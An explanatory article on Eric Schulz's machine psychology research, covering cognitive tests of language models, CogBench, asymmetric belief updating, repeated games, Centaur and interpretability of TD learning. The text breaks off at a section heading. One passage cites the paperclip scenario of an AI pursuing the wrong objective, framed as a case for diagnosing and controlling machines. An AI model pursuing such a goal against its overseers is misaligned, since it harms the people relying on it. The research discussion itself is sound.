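# Eric Schulz's machine psychology program and its significance for AI evaluation and alignment

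## What is machine psychology, and how is a language model tested as a participant?

Machine psychology is the study of AI models through behavioral experiments adapted from psychology. The experimenter tests a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, in place of a human volunteer. The experimenter describes a gamble or a game to the model in words, records its choices, and uses them to infer a property that can't be observed directly, such as how averse to risk the model is. Psychologists call such a property a construct. Developers and outside researchers test models in many other ways, mostly to learn how well a model performs or whether it is dangerous, while machine psychology focuses more on how a model arrives at its choices.

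Eric Schulz, a cognitive scientist, leads one of the groups most closely tied to the approach. He took his doctorate at University College London in 2017 and spent two years at Harvard. From 2019 to 2023 he led the Computational Principles of Intelligence group at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen. His Helmholtz Munich profile page, *Dr. Eric Schulz*, lists him as director of its Institute for Human-Centered AI since December 2023 and as Professor of Machine Psychology at the Technical University of Munich. In a May 2024 interview, Helmholtz Munich's *Teaching AI Psychological Skills for Better Diagnosis and Therapies*, he said that nobody understands much about how these models "tick" and that he wants to help make them beneficial for everyone. In the longer term, he wants a model for psychiatry that would find behavioral signatures of mental illness and predict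 how a patient will respond to treatment. Kristin Witte, a doctoral researcher under Schulz, describes her own work as "psychiatry for AI and AI for psychiatry".

The psychiatric interest is older than the work on language models. In *Computational Psychiatry for Computers*, Schulz and Dayan (2020) argued that any agent acting in a complex and uncertain world faces the same limits as people and so can go wrong in similar ways. It may pursue the wrong objective, and their example was Nick Bostrom's imagined AI that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. It may also carry habits into a new environment where they do harm, or rely on shortcuts that approximate the right answer badly. Schulz and Dayan wanted to diagnose such faults in order to control machines and limit the damage.

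The name "machine psychology" came from Thilo Hagendorff, who leads a research group in Stuttgart and wrote the first version of *Machine Psychology* (2023) alone. In the same year, Schulz and his colleague Marcel Binz published experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3 under the older label of cognitive psychology. IRIS3D's *New Publication* (2024), a notice from Hagendorff's group, recounts that he assembled a team to rewrite his paper as the idea gained momentum. The 2024 rewrite added authors from Google DeepMind, the Munich institute and the Technical University. *Science Advances* published a version in 2026 as "Machine psychology for language models", with Hagendorff as first author and Schulz as last.

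### The model as a participant

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) compares this to making a die with billions of sides, on which more likely words get more sides, and rolling it. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. A base model has been trained only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters like. Both stages can affect an experiment's results, since a model's choice may reflect the text it was first trained on or the behavior it learned in post-training.

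To run a trial, the experimenter writes out the instructions and the options, and the model completes the text with its answer. The experimenter then adds the outcome ("you won 46 points") and asks for the next choice. In a simple setup, the model's only information about the experiment is this growing transcript, so the transcript has to include anything a human volunteer would remember from earlier rounds.

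Researchers can examine the inside of a model in a way that no one can examine a person, but Schulz said in the interview that they should still study behavior because the models are black boxes. He said nobody can understand a model just by looking at its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. *Machine Psychology* adds that behavior is what users encounter, and that experimenters can measure it in commercial models whose weights are secret. On this view, work on the internals complements behavioral research and also needs a well-described behavior to explain.

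### Designing the experiment

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model explores, and it sometimes picks the option it has the least information about. The model may be choosing that option because little is known about it, which is called directed exploration, or its choices may simply be noisy. A good hypothesis includes both the construct being tested and the rival explanation, and a good task is one in which the two predict different choices.

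The horizon task distinguishes players who deliberately seek information from those whose choices simply become more random. In this two-armed bandit task, the player chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The experimenter dictates the first four plays, and the player then gets either one free play (a short game) or six (a long game). Information from a free play is useful only if more plays follow, so a directed explorer should favor the less familiar machine in long games but not in short ones. A player who only gets noisier in long games should spread its choices more evenly over both machines. The short games serve as a control because they differ from the long ones only in the number of free plays. A further control uses games in which the player has seen both machines equally often, so curiosity about the less familiar one cannot explain its choices.

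Next the experimenter varies the surface. The machines get new names, the order of the options flips, a different story surrounds the same payouts. A model that prefers whichever machine comes first has a response habit, and the experimenter would otherwise have mistaken it for a strategy. Then come many games with fresh payouts, and at the end a computational model of the choices. For the horizon task a standard form gives the probability of choosing machine A as

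$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\frac{\Delta R + \alpha\,\Delta I + b}{\sigma}\right)}$$

Here $\Delta R$ is A's average payout so far minus B's. $\Delta I$ is $+1$ if A is the less familiar machine, $-1$ if B is, and $0$ if the player has seen them equally often. The analyst fits the other three numbers to the choices: the information bonus $\alpha$, the preference for one side $b$, and the amount of noise $\sigma$.

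Suppose A gave 46 points on its single play and B averaged 50 over three. With $\alpha = 6$ and no side preference, A is 2 points ahead, so the player will choose it more than half the time despite its lower average. An $\alpha$ near zero in the short games and 6 in the long ones suggests directed exploration. If $\alpha$ stays the same while $\sigma$ rises, the extra exploration is noise.

A benchmark score for the same games would be the number of points won. Two models could get the same score even if one explored and the other got lucky, and a model could score badly for reasons that are not clear from the score. In *Is Machine Psychology here?*, Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024) report Hagendorff's view that machine psychology is used for diagnosis, while benchmarking establishes performance. The two overlap, since one can always rank models by their fitted parameters, but an experimenter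 who wants those parameters has to build in the controls from the start.

### What can go wrong

*Machine Psychology* first warns about contamination, which occurs when a test, or a close copy of it, is in a model's training data. Psychology's famous puzzles are in textbooks and on thousands of web pages, usually with the answer, so a model that gets one right may be repeating an answer it saw in training. The remedy is to write new items with the same structure, or to have a program generate them.

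Testing a model is also difficult because its behavior depends heavily on its context. According to *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition*, this context includes the user's instructions, any worked examples, and system-level rules that set a role for the model. A result found with one phrasing of a prompt therefore can't be assumed to hold for others. Engineering shortcuts that make a model cheaper to run add further uncertainty.

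This is also why testing a model on only a few prompts is misleading, even if the experimenter repeats each one a thousand times. Löhn and colleagues point out that switching off the randomness in a model's output makes its answers perfectly repeatable, but that those answers then cover only a small fragment of its behavior.

The authors are also wary of self-reports. A model will answer fluently when asked whether it is anxious, but its training text is full of people answering that question, and post-training may have taught it what an assistant should say. Neither is a reason to think the answer reflects an inner state. A stock reply is less useful in a task where the model has to make choices that have consequences later in the game.

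Researchers need to interpret a model's failures as carefully as its successes. Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A child who fails a puzzle may have misunderstood the question. Similarly, a model may fail the horizon task because the transcript was confusing, or because it was trained during post-training to explain its answers when the experimenter wanted a single letter. A few worked examples might be enough to change the result. Failing one version of a task therefore shows only that the ability did not appear under those conditions. The evidence that the model lacks the ability gets stronger if it keeps failing as the experimenter removes other obstacles.

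A dispute over theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs to others, shows how hard it is to interpret these tests. According to Löhn and colleagues, Michal Kosinski gave GPT-4 a task about a container with unexpected contents and concluded that the ability emerges once models are large enough. Tomer Ullman made trivial changes to the items and got the opposite result. This weakens the case that GPT-4's original success showed theory of mind, but it does not by itself prove that GPT-4 lacked the ability, since the altered items could have caused the model to fail for some other reason.

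### Do the tests measure the same thing?

Testing a language model as a participant assumes that a test built for people measures the same construct in a machine. Löhn and colleagues think that most researchers have not justified this assumption. They derived seven requirements from the professional standards for human testing. A test should give stable results, measure what it is supposed to measure, and suit the format in which the model reads and answers. Its items should not appear in the model's training data. Researchers who compare several models should show that the test is valid for each one, and those who translate a test should validate the translation. The procedure should also be open enough for others to repeat.

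They then reviewed 25 studies from June 2022 to September 2023, which used 34 tests for 12 constructs. None gave evidence on all the requirements, even though the reviewers gave full marks for any evidence. Most took no measures against contamination. Nine changed the test items, but a changed item may no longer measure what the original did. Only one study, from Schulz's group, showed that its rephrased items still measured the same thing. Julian Coda-Forno and colleagues had given a model an anxiety questionnaire in original and reworded form and found that the answers correlated and that the final scores did not differ significantly.

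A deeper worry is that human psychological constructs may not apply to models. A model has no body and no surroundings beyond its input, so "anxiety" may not name anything in it that resembles the human condition. Nobody knows whether models and people reach their answers by comparable processes. It also isn't clear what the test subject is, because one model can answer like a single person on some items and like a whole population on others. Löhn and colleagues conclude that comparing the test scores of people and models is currently inadvisable, and that models may need constructs of their own.

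The rules in *Machine Psychology* partly answer this objection. New items address contamination, varied wording tests whether responses are stable, and controls rule out some of the other things a task might be measuring. The objection also applies more strongly to questionnaires than to tasks like the bandit. An anxiety score can be interpreted only by reference to the people on whom psychologists developed the scale, whereas the information bonus $\alpha$ describes a pattern of choices, whatever produced them. But the other things psychologists have learned about exploration in people, such as what drives it or which symptoms go with it, have to be established again for models.

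How strictly to require this validation is debatable. Coda-Forno and colleagues also checked whether anxiety scores were related to behavior on cognitive tasks, and the reviewers objected that no one had validated the comparison task on language models either. Taken literally, that standard would rule out every first test, because there would be no validated test to compare it with. The demand for openness is easier to act on. Only two of the 25 studies fully met it, mostly because the companies that own the models can withdraw them at any time. Schulz has since co-written *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* with a large group of researchers.

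### Centaur, the reverse direction

The group also does the reverse, training a model on people's choices to learn about people. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments transcribed into plain text, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict the choices. They left its original weights unchanged and added new ones that made up 0.15% of the total. The journal version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, came out in *Nature* in July 2025.

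The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of participants whose data the team had held back better than specialized cognitive models did in all but one experiment. Its average error (negative log-likelihood, where lower is better) was 0.44, against 0.56 for the cognitive models and 0.58 for plain Llama. These errors correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 57% and 56% for the choice a person actually made. Centaur also still performed better when a familiar task had a new story, with magic carpets in place of the spaceships in the training data.

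Schröder and colleagues made the opposite change, keeping the wording nearly the same but altering the meaning. They slightly edited 30 short moral scenarios. For example, a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became a campaign to release *rightfully* convicted ones. They collected ratings from four models and from 374 people, each of whom saw either the originals or the edited versions. On a scale from −4 to +4, people's average rating moved by 2.20 points per scenario and Centaur's by 1.25. Plain Llama's moved by 1.18, so Centaur's training on human choices made almost no difference here. Ratings of the original and edited items correlated at .54 for people and .83 for Centaur. The difference between these correlations was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but separate regression lines for people and Centaur fit the data significantly better than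 a shared one.

These results count against the claim in the paper's abstract that Centaur can predict behavior in *any* experiment expressible in natural language. But thirty scenarios of one type can't show how far Centaur generalizes, and its ratings of the edited items still correlated with people's at .61.

Other criticisms would stand even if Centaur's predictions improved. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought, and calls it a step toward a unified model of behavior without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing human choices shows that a model shares the processes behind them. Binz and Schulz seem to accept that prediction is only a start. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI That Thinks Like Us*, they next want to look inside Centaur to find out which patterns of computation correspond to which ways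 of making decisions.

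## What have the experiments found about bias, exploration, belief updating and cooperation?

Most of the group's best-known results come from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Anthropic's first Claude models and Meta's Llama 2, all released between 2020 and 2023. These results are now mainly of historical interest as descriptions of AI, although some of the same behavior has appeared in newer models.

### Bias and causal reasoning in GPT-3

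Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, began by giving GPT-3 twelve vignettes, short puzzles that psychologists had long used on people. It got six right, and its six mistakes were all ones that people commonly make. Given a description of Linda, an outspoken and politically active woman, it answered that she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat cost $1.00 more than the ball, it answered that the ball cost 10 cents instead of 5.

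GPT-3 gave much stranger answers when the puzzles were changed slightly. In one puzzle, 15% of a city's cabs are blue and 85% are green. When asked how likely it was that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%. Another puzzle involves choosing which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. GPT-3 picked the right two, but picked a wrong pair when the same cards were listed in a different order. It still priced the ball at 10 cents when the puzzle was changed to the nonsensical premise that the bat cost $1.00 more than the bat. GPT-3 may have seen the original puzzles in its training data, which would explain the contrast, so its original twelve answers are weak evidence about how it reasoned.

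The same journal published two replies to the study. Richard Shiffrin and Melanie Mitchell wrote a commentary, *Probing the psychology of AI models*, and Massimo Stella and colleagues (2023) argued in a letter that the psychology of such models has to extend beyond human biases. The black cab illustrates the letter's point, because a test that sorts answers into "correct" and "typical human error" has no category for it.

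Binz and Schulz trusted their other experiments more because a program generated the items. On more than 13,000 choices between gambles, the largest version of GPT-3 beat chance but did worse than people, and the three smaller versions did no better than guessing. Even within this one type of task, the largest version was only partly human-like, showing three of the six biases that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found in people. It preferred guaranteed outcomes to risky ones, changed its choice when the same outcomes appeared as losses instead of gains, and gave too much weight to differences between small probabilities.

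GPT-3 also seemed able to plan. In the two-step task, the player picks one of two spaceships and looks for treasure on the planet where it lands. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes lands on the other one. Suppose a ship lands on the wrong planet and the player finds treasure. A player who just repeats choices that led to treasure will take the same ship again, but one who has learned the routes will switch, because the other ship is more likely to reach that planet. GPT-3 tended to switch, a kind of choice psychologists call model-based.

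GPT-3 did much worse at reasoning about cause and effect. It read about substances in wine casks and had to predict how often one of them, C, would be present. In one version, A causes both B and C. Finding B in a cask then suggests that A is there, and so C probably is too, but adding B by hand gives no evidence about A or C. In the other version, B causes A, which causes C, so finding B and adding B should lead to the same prediction. GPT-3 gave identical answers to both versions. Its answers were mostly right for the first and wrong for the second, and Binz and Schulz concluded that its success on the first was probably an accident.

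### Directed exploration

GPT-3 did better than people on the horizon task, the slot-machine game in which a player has either one or six free choices left. Its average regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best machine, was 2.72 points, compared with 3.24 for people. But it did this without directed exploration, which people show by trying the less familiar machine more often in long games. The length of the game had no detectable effect on how often GPT-3 chose that machine (coefficient −0.15 ± 0.27) or on how noisy its choices were.

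A player can do well this way because the four dictated plays at the start give some information about both. Picking the machine with the better average is often good enough.

Binz and Schulz repeated the task with twelve combinations of story, currency and labels. GPT-3 did not show directed exploration in any of them. In some versions that replaced slot machines with investment funds, it even favored the option it had more information about, which they interpreted as caution about money. They suggested that a model that learns passively from text has little reason to acquire curiosity, whereas people learn by asking questions and trying things. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because it did not vary how a model had learned.

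### CogBench: 35 models on seven tasks

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) then tested whether GPT-3 was unusual by running 35 models through seven experiments, which yielded ten behavioral measures.

| Task | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Guess which urn a ball came from | Weight on prior odds; weight on new evidence |
| Horizon task | Directed exploration; random exploration |
| Slot machines whose payouts switch, with confidence ratings | Metacognition (whether confidence tracks accuracy) |
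| Slot machines with stable payouts | Learning rate; optimism bias |
| Two-step task | Model-based choice |
| Money now or more money later | Preference for immediate rewards |
| Inflate a balloon for points until it pops or you stop | Risk-taking |

They reported results for seven well-known models in detail, scaling each measure so that a random player scored 0 and the average person scored 1. Six of the seven scored higher than the average person on the horizon task, and almost all of those six did so without exploring the way people do. GPT-3's behavior was therefore common among 2023 models.

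The balloon task shows most clearly why behavior should be measured separately from performance. Models either took no risks or pumped until the balloon burst. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version behaved in opposite ways but got the same poor score.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then used regression to test which model features were associated with which behaviors. Larger models performed better and were more model-based. Models whose post-training used human feedback had more accurate confidence ratings, and their overall profile was 11.7% closer to the human one. The paper also describes them as about twice as similar to people, but that figure comes from a two-dimensional map meant mainly for visualization, so the 11.7% figure is safer to use. Fine-tuning on code made no clear difference. Contrary to the team's expectation, proprietary models took more risks than open ones.

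These are correlations across models that differed in many ways at once. Most of the 35 were variants of Llama 2, so they provide less evidence than 35 unrelated models would, even though the regression accounted for model families. Companies also kept important details of their closed models secret. The group has since found evidence against its finding on human feedback, concluding in 2026 that post-training makes language models less human-like.

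A smaller experiment varied the prompt for five of the models. Telling them to reason step by step improved accuracy on the urn task by 9% and model-based choice by 65%. Telling them to "take a step back" and first identify the general principles improved accuracy by 3% and model-based choice by 119%. Both results were preliminary.

### When good news counts for more

CogBench found that almost all the models it reported in detail had an optimism bias, meaning they learned more from pleasant surprises than from unpleasant ones. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) studied when this happens in a single model, Claude 1.3.

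The analysis starts from a standard rule for belief updating:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

$Q$ is the player's current estimate of what a machine pays, $r$ is the reward it has just paid, and $r - Q$ is the surprise. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves toward the new reward. At 0 the estimate stays the same, and at 1 it becomes equal to the new reward. To test for asymmetry, the analyst fits one learning rate, $\alpha^+$, for rewards above the estimate and another, $\alpha^-$, for rewards below it.

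**Illustration (invented numbers).** Let $Q = 0.5$, $\alpha^+ = 0.4$ and $\alpha^- = 0.1$.

- After a win ($r = 1$), the new estimate is $0.5 + 0.4 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.70$.
- After a loss ($r = 0$), it is $0.5 + 0.1 \times (0 - 0.5) = 0.45$.

The two surprises are equally large, but the win moves the estimate four times as far. If the machine wins half the time, the estimate will average 0.8 in the long run rather than the true 0.5, because the upward and downward steps balance only at that value ($0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.1 \times 0.8$).

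Claude's asymmetry was more extreme. In the first experiment, it visited four casinos 24 times each. On each visit it chose between two slot machines and saw only the outcome of its choice. Over 50 runs, its fitted learning rates averaged 0.87 for outcomes that were better than expected and 0.10 for those that were worse. People showed a weaker form of the same bias in the original version of the experiment.

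In the second experiment, Claude also saw what the other machine would have paid. It again learned more from better-than-expected payouts on the machine it had chosen, but it learned more from worse-than-expected ones on the machine it had passed up. A model with two learning rates, one for outcomes that supported the choice and one for outcomes that counted against it, described the data better than a model with four. This pattern looks more like confirmation bias than general optimism.

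In the third experiment, the prompt said that "someone else played" on some visits. Claude weighted good and bad news from those visits equally, but still learned more from good news about its own choices in the same games, with rates of 0.35 for good news and 0.08 for bad. People also lose the bias when someone else makes the choice.

Schubert and colleagues trained small networks from scratch to win as much as possible in such games. The networks developed the same three patterns and outscored both Claude and people, although nobody had instructed them to be optimistic and they had no human text to copy optimism from. The asymmetry may therefore be a good strategy in these tasks, perhaps because it stops a player from abandoning a good machine after one loss.

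The study did not include tasks where asymmetric updating lowers the score, which is where it would matter most. It also inferred the learning rates from choices, and a tendency to repeat the last choice could produce a similar pattern. Schubert and colleagues accept that another process might explain the pattern they found.

### Cooperation and taking turns

In a game against another player, unlike on a slot machine, the best choice depends on what the other player does. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, two GPT-3.5-era models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. The models played 144 kinds of two-player game for ten rounds each, with prompts that stated the payoffs and labelled the options with neutral letters. GPT-4 did best overall, earning 85% of the maximum on average. The team then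 looked closely at two games.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Defect** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

In any single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but both players score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If they know which round is the last, then under standard game theory they should still defect in every round. They have no future cooperation to protect in the last round, so both should defect then. This means they also have none to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

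Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round but never again. This held under nearly all changes of wording, labels and currency.

Akata and colleagues call this unforgiving and selfish, but it also wins the most points against this particular opponent. A player that cooperates in round one and defects afterward finishes with 90 points, while one that forgives immediately finishes with 72. Defecting does lower the two players' combined total, from 154 points to 100. The game therefore can't show whether GPT-4 was retaliating or maximizing its own score. When the prompt told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect only once, it defected in every round, which fits score maximizing better.

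GPT-4 started cooperating again after the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. The preprint, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), reports that this happened in round three. People also forgive more readily when they know the other player can make mistakes.

GPT-4's failure in the second game is harder to excuse. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to do the same thing but disagree about which:

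| | Other picks football | Other picks ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

People often settle on taking turns. When Akata and colleagues gave GPT-4 a partner that alternated between the two options, GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time. The players matched in only half the rounds, so GPT-4 scored 50 points over ten rounds, when taking turns would have earned it 85.

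GPT-4 could nevertheless predict the pattern. When asked for the partner's next move, it answered correctly from round five onward, or from round three when it was only watching the game, but it did not act on these predictions. When the team had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own, a prompt they call social chain-of-thought, it began to alternate from round five.

In another experiment, 195 people played both games against GPT-4 after being told that their opponent could be a person or an artificial agent. One group played against ordinary GPT-4 and the other against GPT-4 with the prediction step. In the Battle of the Sexes, the second group coordinated more often and scored higher. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second group had slightly more mutual cooperation, but there was no detectable difference in scores (p = 0.64). People were also more likely to think that the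 version with the prediction step was human. So the improvement seen with a scripted partner carried over to real people, at least where the game rewarded coordination.

### Newer models

Later in 2023, Hagendorff and two colleagues reported that human-like intuitive mistakes had emerged as language models grew but were gone in ChatGPT. GPT-3's answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle is therefore not good evidence of a weakness in language models in general.

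The evidence on exploration is more mixed. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, which Schulz's group trained on human choices. In each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions to brew and guessed its recipe. A surprise test at the end covered all six potions.

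People switched between potions and got 64% of the test right. GPT-5 and Qwen3 succeeded more often than people during the game but less often in the test, because they tended to keep brewing potions they already knew how to make. Claude did poorly throughout, though it improved when the task used acrobatic moves instead of potions. Gemini repeated potions about as often as people did and learned nearly every recipe. With step-by-step reasoning, Gemini repeated potions less often than people did, and the gap between game and test performance narrowed for GPT-5 and Qwen3.

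Some, but not all, models from 2025 thus share GPT-3's tendency to exploit what it knows. The game still did not test directed exploration in the strict sense, because it did not vary how useful new information would be, and a player who had not been told about the test had no particular reason to prepare for it.

*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the University of California, Los Angeles, provides a more direct comparison for the repeated games. It has models do experiments in a web browser, as online volunteers do. Four inexpensive models, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3-VL 235B, each attempted ten experiments ten times. Only 167 of the 400 sessions passed every check for completion, mostly because the model signalled completion too early.

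The models still had trouble taking turns. With an alternating partner in the Battle of the Sexes, they coordinated significantly better than chance in 2 of the 23 sessions that could be tested. This resembles GPT-4's earlier failure, but the test is hard to pass. With 15 rounds and a 50% chance of matching in each round, a model needs at least 12 matches. A model that guessed for five rounds and then alternated perfectly would only just pass.

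In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the model's previous move, so steady cooperation earned the most until the last round. This removes the ambiguity in the earlier experiment, where defecting earned more. In all 12 sessions where Fernandez and colleagues could test it, models cooperated significantly more than half the time after the opponent had cooperated. But these sessions, all from Gemini and Kimi, are a biased sample. The opponent kept cooperating only if the model did, so a model that mostly defected would rarely have produced enough rounds to test.

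Whether newer models forgive is even less clear, because only one session had enough of both kinds of opponent move to compare the responses. CogArena also can't test whether newer models have acquired directed exploration, because its bandit game never varies the number of choices left.

Fernandez and colleagues ran one stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, once per experiment. It matched human patterns more closely than the average of the cheaper models on eight of the ten experiments, but on the repeated games its score was only slightly higher, 0.50 against 0.44. The cheaper models' scores often changed a lot between sessions, so we can't tell from a single run whether the stronger model is better at taking turns.

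## What do interpretability tools add to the behavioral experiments?

Two explanations of a model's behavior sometimes predict the same choices. Suppose a model keeps finding the shortest route to a goal on a small grid. It may have learned how valuable each move is from each square, or it may be copying its best game so far. If every game starts from the same square, both methods produce nearly the same moves.

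When two methods would produce the same behavior on a task, researchers can design a harder task on which they would produce different behavior, or look inside the model for a quantity that only one of the methods needs. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, did both with Llama 3 70B, whose weights are public. Schulz's group had no access to Claude's weights in its study of belief updating.

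### The temporal difference error

They looked for the temporal difference (TD) error, a quantity that many programs use to learn by trial and error. Neuroscientists have linked similar signals to dopamine in several species.

The rule for belief updating in the previous section compared a reward with the player's estimate of it. That isn't enough when a choice pays off only later, so the TD error also counts the value of the situation that the choice leads to:

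$$\delta = r + \gamma \max Q(\text{next}) - Q(\text{now})$$

$r$ is the immediate reward, and $Q(\text{now})$ is the current estimate of the choice's value, including later rewards. $\max Q(\text{next})$ is the estimated value of the best choice available afterward. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The learner then adds $\alpha\delta$ to its estimate, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. This method is called Q-learning.

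In this example with invented numbers, a choice brings no immediate reward ($r = 0$) but leads to a situation worth 1.0. The current estimate is 0.5 and $\gamma = 0.9$.

$$\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times 1.0 - 0.5 = 0.4$$

The choice turned out better than expected, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.54. From the same event, a "myopic" learner, which counts only immediate rewards ($\gamma = 0$), would get an error of −0.5 and lower its estimate to 0.45.

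### Looking for the signal in Llama

In the first task, Llama chose left or right, which led to an "apple" or an "orange" state but earned no points. It then chose left or right again and got a reward. A learner that considered only immediate rewards would have no reason to prefer either option at the first choice. Llama played 100 runs of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven rounds of each run to give it some experience. It scored well above chance and often found the best route, while the smaller Llama 3 8B did no better than chance.

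Q-learning predicted Llama's choices better than the myopic model did, with a total error (negative log-likelihood) of 2,729 against 2,864. The gap is modest but statistically reliable (p = 0.001). A model that only repeated earlier choices did worse than guessing.

The team then looked inside. Llama processes text in 80 successive blocks, and between blocks it represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers. A single number often plays a part in representing several unrelated things, which makes the raw list hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits this activity into many features, few of them active at once. It converts the list $h$ into feature activations $z$ and then tries to rebuild the list from them. Training minimizes

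$$\lVert h - \tilde{h} \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert z \rVert_1^2$$

where $\tilde{h}$ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction and the second penalizes feature activity, with $\beta$ setting the balance, so the network learns to describe each list with only a few features.

Demircan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for every block and every task. For the first task they used 18,000 records of activity, including some from versions where the rewards or routes changed partway through, because such surprises produce large TD errors. They fitted a Q-learning program to the games, calculated its TD error at each step, and correlated that error with each feature.

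The best-matching feature, in block 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error, so the two shared about a third of their variance. This figure somewhat overstates the match, since it is the highest from 80 autoencoders and the team averaged the TD error over the last four moves partly because this fit Llama well. Comparisons between rival signals are more informative, because each signal is matched with its own best feature.

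The clearest comparison between TD learning and counting comes from a task without rewards. Llama read a long sequence of object names and had to predict the next one. There were 15 names in three groups, and any name could be followed by only four others, so even perfect knowledge would give 25% accuracy. Llama reached 24.3%. It could have done this by counting which names follow which. TD learning would instead produce a successor representation, a longer-range map of which names tend to come up later. Llama's features matched this map better than the table of counts (0.62 against 0.49), and they matched the TD errors much better than the surprise signal that counting would produce (0.60 against 0.18). The team got the same ordering when it compared whole patterns of activity without an autoencoder.

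In the remaining task, Llama read a transcript of a Q-learning program crossing a five-by-five grid and predicted the program's moves. Llama's predictions were worse when the team randomized the rewards in the transcript but left the moves unchanged, so it was not just memorizing them.

A reviewer suggested that Llama might be copying the best game so far, the simpler method described at the start of this section. On the small grid, this "look-up" method made nearly the same predictions as Llama, but Llama's features matched the values from Q-learning better than those from look-up. The team then used a seven-by-seven grid with a random starting square in each game. Look-up stayed near chance, but Llama still learned to predict the moves. The internal evidence had therefore correctly counted against look-up when Llama's choices on the small grid could not rule it out. However, the larger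 grid gave stronger evidence against look-up, and that test did not require interpretability tools.

Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B also had features that closely followed the TD error, with correlations similar to Llama's, even though both models performed worse than Llama on the first task. A model can evidently contain such a signal without making good use of it.

### Switching the signal off

To find out whether Llama used the signal, Demircan and colleagues used lesioning, a method from neuroscience. Before each choice in the first task, they replaced the activity in block 34 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, with the matching feature set to zero. Llama scored lower, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. As a control, they instead switched off the block's feature that correlated most weakly with the TD error. This did not make Llama's choices less like Q-learning, so the reconstruction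 alone can't explain the change.

They also multiplied the feature by −10. Afterward, features in the later blocks matched both the Q-values and the TD errors less well, which suggests that those blocks build on the signal.

| Task | Correlation with TD error | Features switched off | Effect on behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two choices, then a reward | 0.58 | One, in block 34 | Lower scores; choices less like Q-learning |
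| Predicting moves on a grid | At least 0.75 | Four, in four blocks | Worse predictions |
| Predicting the next name | 0.60 | One, in block 64 | Accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9% |

The second column gives correlational evidence, and the last column gives causal evidence, which a purely behavioral experiment could not have provided. Still, the effect in the last task was partial. Guessing among the 15 names would be right about 7% of the time, so Llama kept most of its ability. Features that matched the TD error also reappeared soon after block 64, so Llama may compute the signal in more than one place.

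The control could have been stricter. A feature unrelated to the TD error may do little in the model, in which case removing it would be harmless anyway. A better control would be an equally active feature that represents something else.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, used tougher controls in a study of models solving math problems, and worked with individual neurons without an autoencoder. Fewer than 1% of the neurons were enough to predict whether a model would get a problem right, and a similarly small set tracked TD errors, here meaning changes in the chance of success as the solution unfolded. They then switched off the top 1% of the success-predicting neurons in one layer at a time. Averaged over four layers, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, compared with 74.6% when they switched off random neurons and 65.8% when they chose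 neurons by a general measure of importance. Factual recall, which they tested in only one layer, barely changed.

This independently supports the idea that language models track expected success, although the main lesion tests used a model that had already been trained with rewards. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary, partly because some of the neurons they removed also have unusually large activity.

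Neither study explains how a model computes the error. Demircan and colleagues found a signal that resembles the TD error and affects Llama's choices. They did not trace the steps that produce this signal or use it to update an estimate, so their paper's title slightly overstates the result.

### Chunks of activity

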